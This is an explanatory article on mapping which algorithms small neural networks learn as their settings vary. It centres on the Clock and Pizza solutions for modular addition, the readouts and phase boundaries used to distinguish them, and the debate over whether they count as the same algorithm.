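# Mapping which algorithms neural networks learn as architecture, training settings and data vary

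## What is being mapped: algorithms, circuits and phase diagrams

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Programmers write the rule that adjusts the weights during training, but they don't write the procedure the trained network uses to get from an input to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that procedure, and most of its case studies analyse a single trained network. A smaller line of research trains many networks on the same task with slightly different settings and maps which settings lead to which procedure.

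Such a chart is informative only if networks can solve the same task in different ways. Adding hours on a clock shows how this is possible. To work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1, one person puts a finger on the 10 and moves it three hours round the dial. Another adds 10 and 3 and subtracts 12. A third has memorized a table of all 144 possible sums. All three are always right, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. Their methods can be told apart only when conditions change. Painting over the dial would stop only the first person, and switching to a thirteen-hour clock would make the table useless.

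Small networks differ in much the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on this kind of addition. Among networks with perfect accuracy, they found two main methods, which they named the Clock and the Pizza. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) describes three algorithms among networks that compute the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. Sun and Toneva started from hand-coded networks, though, and in the L1 case a second network generated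 the weights. Both results show that an architecture can implement several algorithms, but it takes experiments to determine which of them ordinary training finds.

### The parts of a network and of a training run

Most of the maps concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or plain symbols, and turns each one into an embedding, a learned list of numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and a standard layer has two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others and brings over a weighted mixture of what they hold. A feed-forward layer (often "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Both kinds add their results to a running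 total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this lets researchers break the computation down into contributions from individual components. At the end, the network produces a logit, or raw score, for every possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest one.

Width is the length of the lists of numbers that the network works with, and depth is the number of layers.

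Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error (the loss) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run, especially the starting weights, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds can produce different networks. Many runs also use weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

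Three phenomena recur in this research. The first is grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In the clock example, this is like someone who has relied on a partial table for weeks suddenly starting to work out the sums.

In-context learning is adaptation without any change to the weights. A trained language model can often perform an unfamiliar task after receiving a few examples of it in its input.

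The induction head is one component that helps make this possible. Suppose "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" comes up again later. An induction head finds the earlier "Marie" and raises the logit of the token that followed it, "Curie". It usually depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came just before. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, describes induction heads as forming very suddenly during training, with a sharp drop in error.

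### Behaviour, algorithm, circuit

Two networks can agree or differ in behaviour, algorithm or circuit. Behaviour is what a network outputs for each input. An algorithm is the procedure that takes it from input to output, described without reference to particular neurons. A circuit is the set of neurons, attention heads and weights that carries out the algorithm in one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formally treats the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and defines a circuit as any subgraph containing at least one path from an input to an output. "Mechanism" is a looser word for how a network produces a behaviour, useful when the difference between algorithm and circuit doesn't matter.

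The scheme is close to one that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for information-processing systems in general, with a computational, an algorithmic and an implementation level. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, illustrate it with birds. Aerodynamics sets the problem of flight for all of them, but some species flap and others soar, and those are different algorithms for the same problem. The muscles and feathers would then be the implementation. (Marr's top level is the problem and its ideal solution, while behaviour here means what the network in fact outputs, mistakes included.)

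Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further out. One programmer may write it with a queue and another with a linked list, and most people would call both the same algorithm even though the compiled code differs a good deal. If the description is coarse enough, every correct network follows the same algorithm, "add the numbers", and if it is detailed enough, no two networks match. For this reason, Sun and Toneva replace the word "algorithm" with "interpretation", which always comes with a chosen level of abstraction. Any claim that two networks run different algorithms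 therefore needs a stated level of detail, and some of the sharpest disagreements in this research stem from that choice.

More than one explanation can also fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced its output perfectly, and single circuits that had more than one valid interpretation. They also tested two candidate algorithms by checking whether interventions on an algorithm's intermediate steps had the same effects as matching interventions on the neurons, and both passed. So when a map labels a network with an algorithm, the safest interpretation is that this candidate did best on the tests the researchers chose.

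### Two kinds of phase diagram

Physicists draw phase diagrams to show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure. In a phase diagram for neural networks, the axes are swept variables, which are settings that the experimenter changes from run to run, such as width, weight decay or the number of training tasks.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) defines an algorithmic phase as a continuous range of settings over which one algorithm, specified in advance, explains the behaviour of the trained networks. A phase diagram then shows which algorithm explains the behaviour at each combination of settings, and a phase boundary is the line where that algorithm changes.

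Because the definition says "in advance", a phase can only be named after an algorithm that somebody has already thought of. The boundaries between phases also need not be perfectly sharp. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, an early example from 2020, points out that a network with finitely many neurons has no sharply distinct regimes, just as a physical system with finitely many particles has no true phase transitions. Networks close to a boundary may well mix two algorithms.

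Many phase diagrams in the literature map performance or how training goes, not algorithms. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) gives a clear example for a network with a single hidden layer that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. It plots the error on unseen photographs against the size of each training step and the variance of the starting weights. The diagram has three regions, and the error is low only in the central one. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) also finds three phases, and recommends using their boundaries to pick settings that train quickly. Both diagrams are useful to someone who wants a working network, but they don't show what procedure the network follows once it works.

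A mechanism map shows how a network generalizes, meaning how it succeeds on examples it did not see in training, while a performance map shows only whether it does. Accuracy alone is not enough to draw a mechanism map. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, both main methods score 100%, so a map of accuracy would show no boundary between them. The loss can be just as uninformative. When Park and colleagues followed networks through training, the loss on familiar kinds of sequence fell smoothly while the balance among four in-context strategies shifted. This shift matters in practice because it could drastically change performance on sequences from new sources. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that good results on a finite test set do not establish which mechanism produced them.

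Outputs are still useful evidence, but accuracy discards nearly all the information in them. The full set of logits, or the change in a network's predictions when its input is shuffled, can distinguish algorithms that accuracy cannot, and both of these mapping studies rely on such evidence.

### What several phases would mean for universality

The universality hypothesis, an older idea, bears on whether such maps should have boundaries at all. It holds that networks trained on similar data arrive at similar internal solutions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They had seen the same curve-detecting neurons in several image-recognition networks, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They suggested that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like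 a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Opinions differ on how much interpretability depends on universality. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* treats understanding large language models as practically doomed without it, since each network might then need decoding from scratch. Olah and colleagues thought the failure of universality would not be fatal to interpretability, and they allowed for intermediate cases where some lessons carry over from model to model and others don't.

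A map with several phases would refute the claim that the same data always leads to the same algorithm, at least at the level of detail the researchers used to draw the map. Universality would still hold locally, so an analysis of one network would apply to others in the same phase. A map without regions, where runs that differ only in their seed learn different algorithms at every setting, would be worse for interpretability. A boundary may also disappear when the algorithms are described more coarsely. McCracken and colleagues argue this for modular addition, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise concludes that universality may still hold there, after presenting the Clock and the Pizza as an apparent counterexample.

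These maps might help researchers predict which models share an algorithm and steer what models learn. Analysing a large model in detail takes a lot of resources, and Sun and Toneva note that analysing a small model is enough if it demonstrably shares the large one's interpretation. A reliable map would let researchers judge beforehand when to expect that. Park and colleagues suggest that careful choices of data, architecture and training length could guide models towards algorithms that generalize better. The same choices might also lead to solutions whose circuits people can find, describe and check with modest effort.

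### The steps of a mapping study

A complete study would go through eight steps, roughly in this order.

1. Choose a task. It has to be cheap enough to train on many times over, and simple enough that people can write down correct solutions themselves. Modular addition is a favourite.
2. Write out the candidate algorithms, memorization included, and work out where their predictions come apart.
3. Pick the swept variables and hold everything else fixed. Training steps can be one of them, since a network may change its algorithm partway through a run.
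4. Define the readouts. A readout is a number computed from a trained network to decide which algorithm it uses. It's wise to have at least two, because a network that follows none of the candidates can still score like one of them on a single readout.
5. Train with several seeds at each setting, so that a lucky start doesn't pass for an effect of the setting.
6. Locate the boundary, along with the width of any zone where the algorithms mix or the seeds disagree.
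7. Explain why the boundary runs where it does. A good explanation also implies which way it should move when some further setting changes.
8. Test the map on new models. Predict the algorithm of networks that played no part in drawing it, preferably larger ones, and then open them up and look.

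## A complete example: modular addition as attention and width vary

Zhong and colleagues (2023) took most of these steps for modular addition and produced the best-known map of learned algorithms. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had found that a small transformer does modular addition by a method that resembles reading a clock. Zhong and colleagues asked whether similar networks learn the same method. They found that changing the attention layer was enough to produce a different one, and they mapped where networks switch from one method to the other. Whether the two methods are different algorithms is still contested, since McCracken and colleagues and *On the geometry and topology of representations* count them as one.

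The task is addition modulo 59, in which the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and 58, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs and held back the other 20% to test generalization. Their default network had one transformer layer, a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer. The neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each run made 20,000 passes through the training data with weight decay. Most runs ended with 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, and the researchers dropped the rest.

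Two reference networks anchor the study. Model B is an ordinary transformer. Model A has constant attention, which means that its heads give both numbers the same fixed weight whatever the numbers are. Model B turned out to use the Clock and Model A the Pizza. (Readers who go to the paper should know that one sentence, at the start of its section on the phase diagram, has these the wrong way round.)

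### How the Clock adds angles

Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. Each embedding in these networks is a list of 128 numbers, but in the right two-dimensional slice of that space, the 59 embeddings usually sit at equal intervals around a circle. The number t sits at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number from 1 to 58, so its coordinates are (cos wt, sin wt).

The value of k sets the order of the numbers around the circle. With k = 1, they are in the usual order, like hours on a clock. With k = 17, the number 1 is 17 places after 0, the number 2 is 34 places after 0, and so on until all 59 places are filled. A trained network usually has several circles with different values of k.

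The Clock adds the two angles. The network only has coordinates to work with, so it needs the formulas from school trigonometry that turn the coordinates of two angles into those of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies these two results by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adds the products. By the same trigonometry, that comes to

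Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Wrapping around at 59 requires no extra step, because adding a full turn to an angle doesn't change its cosine.

On a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the candidate in the next place scores cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. Adding up the scores from several circles widens this gap, since a candidate next to the answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that added modulo 113 and found that it relied on five circles. A sum of five cosine waves of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything else cut it by 70%.

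Every term in the two formulas for the angle sum is a product of a function of a and a function of b. In an attention head, the weights given to positions and the content they multiply both depend on the tokens, so the head multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. A ReLU layer takes weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero, so it can approximate a product but not compute one directly. In Model A the attention weights never change, so the attention layer can only add the embeddings together.

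### How the Pizza gets by without multiplying

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings, which is useful because the midpoint's position depends on the sum. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 3 lies in the direction the hour hand points at half past two. The midpoint of 1 and 4, which also add up to 5, lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. 11 and 6 add up to 17, which is 5 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards half past eight. All pairs with the sum 5 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. If the disc is a pizza with cuts between these lines, each answer corresponds to two opposite slices.

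In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the large brackets is a direction at half the required angle. The multiplier depends only on the difference between the numbers. It sets how far the midpoint is from the centre, and when it is negative, it flips the midpoint to the opposite slice. To get the answer, the network has to remove the multiplier's sign and double the angle.

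Absolute values do both at once, thanks to a convenient near-coincidence:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. Call the midpoint's coordinates x and y. Then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b)), which is the cosine of the full angle sum multiplied by a factor that can't be negative. Turning the axes by 45° and repeating the trick gives the matching sine: (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × sin(w(a + b)). The last step is the same as in the Clock, and the result is

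Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This procedure never multiplies a by b. An absolute value needs two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the four absolute values above would take eight neurons per circle. Zhong and colleagues describe the main difference between the algorithms as the Clock's need for multiplication, where the Pizza needs only absolute values.

Trained networks use more neurons than the minimum needed to double the angle. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues counted 44 neurons working on a single circle, and the neurons' combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the angle. This showed that the doubling happens, but they had not explained why so many different weights combine to produce it.

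Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They trained 151 constant-attention networks from different seeds and examined one closely. Each of its neurons responds most strongly to midpoints at some angle φ and raises the logits of answers around the angle 2φ. The angles φ are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up many such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron, and the exact area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). For the four circles in this network, the estimate came within 3% to 5% of the exact value. The explanation also fits many of the other networks, but not all. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input side as on its output side.

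### A sum that one circle can hardly do

The extra factor in the Pizza logit is also a weakness. If two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but numbers 29 places apart nearly are.

Take 40 + 14 = 54. The three main circles in Model A had k = 17, k = 3 and k = 44. On a circle with a given k, the number t occupies place kt, counted modulo 59, which puts the two numbers here:

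| Circle | Place of 40 | Place of 14 | Places apart | Pizza factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 31 | 2 | 29 | 0.027 |
| k = 3 | 2 | 42 | 19 | 0.53 |
| k = 44 | 49 | 26 | 23 | 0.34 |

On the first circle the factor is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.027, so the correct answer gets a logit of 0.027 from this circle instead of the 1 it would get in a Clock. Its lead over the neighboring candidate shrinks in proportion, from 0.006 to about 0.00015, and a tiny error in the weights could reverse their order.

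The other circles have to compensate for it. If the network gives all three circles equal weight, the correct answer, 54, totals 0.90. The strongest wrong answers, 15 and 34, are on either side of 54 on the k = 3 circle and each total 0.82. The network still gets the sum right, but by a much smaller margin than for two numbers that are close together on every circle.

Model A also contained a more specific remedy. Each of its main circles came with a second circle, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza, where the angle between any two numbers is twice as large. Numbers almost half a turn apart on the main circle are therefore almost a full turn apart on the second, so they nearly coincide. The accompanying circle adds −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, up to a scaling factor. The first factor, −cos(w(a − b)), is largest when a and b are half a turn apart on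 the main circle, which is where the main circle's own contribution is weakest. For 40 and 14 on the k = 17 circle, this factor is 0.999.

By the end of training, removing these extra circles lowered Model A's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In a constant-attention network that had made only 600 passes through the data, removing a similar pattern lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to fill the gaps and that weight decay later prunes them. The measurements fit this conjecture, but they come from very few networks.

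### Testing the formulas on the two reference networks

The two formulas imply that when a network has to rely on a single circle, a Clock should do equally well whatever the difference between a and b, but a Pizza should fail at particular differences. To test this, Zhong and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most. In these networks the leading directions come in pairs, and each pair spans one circle. The researchers replaced the full embeddings with a version that kept only one pair, then ran the network with its other weights unchanged. They call this circle isolation.

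With one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero at specific values of a − b, as the Pizza formula implies. With three circles it was 91.4%, although a footnote gives 99.7% for the three main circles and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. Model B reached 100% with six components, and its accuracy with isolated circles did not depend on a − b. However, the logits Model B gave to correct answers varied with a + b, whereas the Clock formula makes them constant. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the final scoring step is imperfect when the other circles are missing.

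They also compared the formulas with Model A's logits directly, using all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. For each of the three isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula scores this high because both formulas contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). Even a perfect Pizza would score about 80% on the Clock formula. The 99% is more informative because it leaves very little of the variance in an isolated circle for any other explanation.

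Together, however, the circles produce logits that fit the Clock formula better. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main constant-attention network, R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.98 for the Clock and 0.86 for the Pizza. They traced this unexpected result to small secondary frequencies in the neurons. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and weakly to its double, and the weak response contributes a term of the same form as the accompanying pizza: −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). This term fills in the dips that the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| leaves, so the total depends much less on a − b and resembles a Clock. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the Clock.

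These results are consistent with those for Model A, because isolating a main circle removes the kind of correction that Yip and colleagues found. But they do mean that a network can compute its answer by the Pizza route and still produce logits that look more like the Clock's. Someone who had only the complete logits and a goodness-of-fit score would have mislabeled this network.

### Three readouts

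Examining every network in this way would take far too long for a sweep, so Zhong and colleagues condensed their observations into three readouts.

**Gradient symmetricity** measures whether the two inputs affect the output in the same way. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how much the logit would change for a tiny change in each coordinate of the embedding. The readout computes the cosine similarity between the gradients for a and b, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and averages it over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. A Pizza uses the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the score is close to 1. In a Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's embedding, and vice versa. For an ideal Clock with a single circle, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all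 pairs.

**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among the 59 pairs that share a difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all 3,481 pairs. The score is 0 if the difference alone determines the logit, since pairs with the same difference then have identical logits, and close to 1 if the difference has no effect. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as typical for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock.

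**Circularity** measures whether the embeddings form circles. If they do, each principal component is a pure cosine wave when plotted against the numbers 0 to 58. Circularity is the share of each component that a single wave can account for, averaged over the first four components. Clock and Pizza both need circles, so circularity can't distinguish them. Instead, a cutoff of 99.5% picks out the networks for which the choice between the two algorithms makes sense.

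The two reference networks score as follows:

| Readout | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Circularity | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |

Model B is clearly not a Pizza by these measures, but its gradient symmetry score of 33% is also some way from the zero of an ideal Clock. Model A's score of 99% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a constant-attention network adds the embeddings together, which all but guarantees symmetric gradients whatever training finds. The score is more informative for networks with learned attention, which could have treated the two inputs differently.

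An ideal Clock gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair, so both standard deviations in distance irrelevance would be zero and their ratio undefined. In a real Clock, the ratio therefore measures the pattern of deviations from this ideal. Because it divides by the total variation, it can also indicate a strong dependence on distance when the logits barely vary.

When the readouts conflicted, Zhong and colleagues treated low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity as ruling out a Clock. The two readouts mostly agreed on Pizzas, since networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1.

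### The sweep and its boundary

To move gradually from Model A to Model B, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate, α. Suppose M is the table of attention weights that a head computes for a given input, and J is a table of the same size filled with ones. The modified head uses

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

At α = 1 this is ordinary attention, and at α = 0 every weight is 1, so the head adds the values from the two positions. In between, the network can still learn where to attend, but the learned attention affects the output less.

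The first set of experiments used single-layer networks with a width of 128 and drew α at random between 0 and 1. The second also used single-layer networks and drew α in the same way, but varied the width from 32 to 512 on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling was equally likely. The third used networks with two, three or four layers, again with a width of 128 and a random α.

At a width of 128, one-layer networks with a low attention rate learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate learned the Clock algorithm. The boundary between the two was almost a straight line when plotted against attention rate and width, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock algorithm.

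The researchers located the boundary with logistic regression, which finds the line that best separates two groups of points. They sorted the runs by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and by whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. Logistic regression on two variables ordinarily gives a straight line, whatever the true shape of the boundary. The evidence that the boundary is nearly linear therefore depends on how cleanly the line separates the runs, and the direction of the slope is more certain than the straightness.

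It is somewhat unclear how abrupt the change is. The paper's introduction describes sharp transitions, but its discussion of the results describes a continuous change and infers that some networks lie between the two algorithms. Such a hybrid is easy to build because each circle in a network can work separately, so some could follow the Clock and others the Pizza.

Zhong and colleagues propose that the algorithm a network learns depends on whether attention or the other layers have more influence. Attention supplies the multiplication that the Clock needs, so a higher α favours the Clock. Widening the network strengthens the other layers, because they then process longer lists of numbers, but each attention weight is still a single number. Wider networks therefore tend towards the Pizza, and need a higher α to learn the Clock.

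This account gets both directions right, and it implies that a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with attention fully on. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024, twice the largest in the sweep, at α = 1. After several tries they obtained a circular network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which is a Pizza by both readouts. The prediction therefore succeeded outside the range used to draw the map, but only in a single network, and they do not report the number of attempts or what the other networks did. The result shows that a Pizza is possible at that width, not that it is the usual outcome. The account is also qualitative, so it can't be used to predict how steep the boundary should be.

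In a network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually disappeared. Perhaps the Pizza forms faster, and the Clock replaces it where attention is strong enough. That would fit the map, but Zhong and colleagues followed only one such run.

Both algorithms and the transition between them still appeared when the researchers replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function, when they gave the two inputs separate sets of embeddings, and when they added an equals sign to the input.

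Changing how the embeddings are combined had a much larger effect. In networks without attention, Zhong and colleagues compared adding the two embeddings with joining them end to end. The networks that joined them were more likely to have non-circular embeddings, and their distance irrelevance was generally very high. When their embeddings were circular, their logits resembled the Clock's but did not match them, and the researchers did not explain their algorithm. Whether a network becomes a Pizza therefore depends on whether its design adds the two embeddings before the first ReLU, as constant attention does, and not only on attention.

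### What the main plot leaves out

The phase diagram shows only runs that passed the circularity test, and most runs failed it. Of all the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, 34.31% had circular embeddings. The share was 9.95% for networks with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

The paper includes a second version of the one-layer plot without the circularity filter, which is visibly noisier. Every network in this version has 100% accuracy on the held-out questions, so the runs missing from the first plot had also learned the task. In some non-circular networks the embeddings lie along a line, and in others they follow a looping three-dimensional curve of the kind that several waves of different frequencies trace out together. Earlier work on modular addition had reported only circular solutions.

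The strictness of the test may explain part of the shortfall. The 99.5% cutoff is only 0.3 percentage points below the scores of the two reference networks, which are unusually clean examples. A network with slightly distorted circles could use the Clock or the Pizza and still be left out of the plot. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many runs fell just below the cutoff.

The filter also affects some parts of the map more than others. Non-circular networks were more common at greater depth, and they also turned up at low attention rates, where Pizzas appear on the map. The data therefore support the claim that a one-layer network with a low attention rate will probably be a Pizza if it ends up with circular embeddings, but not that any such network will learn the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular algorithms for future study, so about two thirds of their one-layer networks,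 and around nine tenths of the deeper ones, have no label on the map.

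## Deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm

The number of phases on a map of modular addition depends on what two networks must have in common to count as running the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues mapped two phases using readouts that depend on how a network combines its two embeddings. Other tests of sameness give one phase, or two phases with a different boundary.

Researchers use four main tests. They can check whether the same formula describes both networks' logits. This is convenient but can mislead, as with the constant-attention network whose complete logits Yip and colleagues found closer to the Clock formula. They can compare the geometry of the representations, meaning the shape each network's internal activity forms when plotted for every input. They can check whether both networks follow the same abstract procedure, even if their weights and geometry differ.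 Or they can intervene by replacing part of one computation with the corresponding part of another and checking that the output changes as expected.

Two networks can pass one of these tests and fail another. The disagreement over the Clock and the Pizza is largely about which test to use.

### One procedure for every network

McCracken and colleagues argue that all networks trained on modular addition follow one abstract procedure. Their starting point is a description of single neurons, which they call the simple neuron model. For addition modulo n, a simple neuron has a frequency k and two preferred numbers, s and t. With w = 2πk/n, it receives the input

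cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

and adds to the logit of each candidate answer c in proportion to

cos(w(c − s − t)).

The neuron's input is largest when a is s and b is t. The right answer is then s + t, and the neuron raises that answer's logit most. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that neurons come to have a single frequency because several frequencies compete within each neuron during training. Their initial strengths and phases determine which one remains.

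A neuron of this kind can't pick out a single number. With a modulus of 66 and k = 11, its response to a depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6, so it treats 1, 7 and 13 alike. Mathematicians call such a set a coset. With a prime modulus like 59, no frequency groups the numbers exactly, but with k = 17 the numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 sit side by side on the circle, and a neuron that responds strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to the other four. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. They prove that simple neurons in the first layer switch on for approximate cosets containing the right answer, and that neurons in later layers respond to combinations of these sets.

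The whole procedure is called the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer to a neighbourhood on its own circle. Neighbourhoods from different circles overlap little except at the answer, so the correct candidate gets the highest logit when the network adds the contributions from all the frequencies.

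This description leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network should learn. Suppose the logits are a sum of m cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The highest possible logit is m, so δ is the lead as a share of the maximum. For a lead of 10% with 95% probability, six frequencies are enough when n = 59, and nine are enough when n = 5,900. The number needed grows logarithmically with n, or O(log n).

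McCracken and colleagues tested this on constant-attention transformers, ordinary transformers and plain feed-forward networks (MLPs). They varied the modulus over several orders of magnitude and included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. In all three designs, the number of frequencies learned fit a logarithmic curve very closely.

The result supports a shared procedure at this coarse level, but it could not have shown whether the networks use different procedures at a finer level. The proof covers only the final sum of waves and assumes nothing about how the earlier layers produce them. A network that multiplies and a network that takes absolute values could both work with about this many frequencies.

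In a second experiment, McCracken and colleagues tested more directly how the networks compute by replacing the inputs to neurons with fitted waves and checking whether the network still worked. MLPs with one to four hidden layers kept 100% accuracy when this was done for every neuron using separate waves in a and b. In transformers, these waves were enough for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. Accuracy stayed high over a large part of the grid of training settings.

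Even at this level of description, networks differ in how many frequencies they learn. An MLP with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings learns every available frequency, or 29 for n = 59. With learned embeddings or a second hidden layer, it learns only a handful. McCracken and colleagues call this change a phase transition and say they do not know why it happens. In their template, the number of frequencies grows with log n, so a network that learns all of them fits it only loosely.

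### A disc where the Clock should be

Most of the same researchers then compared the geometry of the networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, from December 2025, builds on a short calculation about simple neurons. Write a neuron's input as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are its phases for the two numbers. If the phases are equal, the input becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

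The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b. If every neuron with this frequency has equal phases, their inputs together encode only the midpoint's position, and the points for all pairs (a, b) fill the disc that the Pizza algorithm cuts into slices. If the phases vary independently, the inputs preserve the positions of a and b separately. Describing both positions takes four coordinates, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

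The Clock's circle appears in neither case because it requires the cosine of w(a + b), which is absent from a simple neuron's input. The theorem therefore rules out the Clock by assuming that neurons are simple, so the case against the Clock depends on whether real neurons fit that assumption.

The researchers downloaded two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, labelled Clock and Pizza. For one frequency in each network, they applied principal component analysis to the inputs of the first-layer neurons. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed a disc when plotted. The neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a dependence on distance that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza. By contrast, in an MLP that concatenated the two embeddings, four components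 each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four designs: constant attention, learned attention, an MLP that adds the embeddings and an MLP that concatenates them. For each design, they estimated what they call a phase alignment distribution by picking neurons at random from the trained networks and recording which pair (a, b) activated each one most. When a neuron's phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b.

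Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was used to compare the distributions. It is zero for identical distributions and rises as they become easier to tell apart. The MMD between constant and learned attention was only 0.034, while the MLP with joined embeddings was 0.20 from constant attention and 0.17 from learned attention. The difference between the two attention settings was still statistically significant, and the networks with learned attention had more neurons away from the diagonal.

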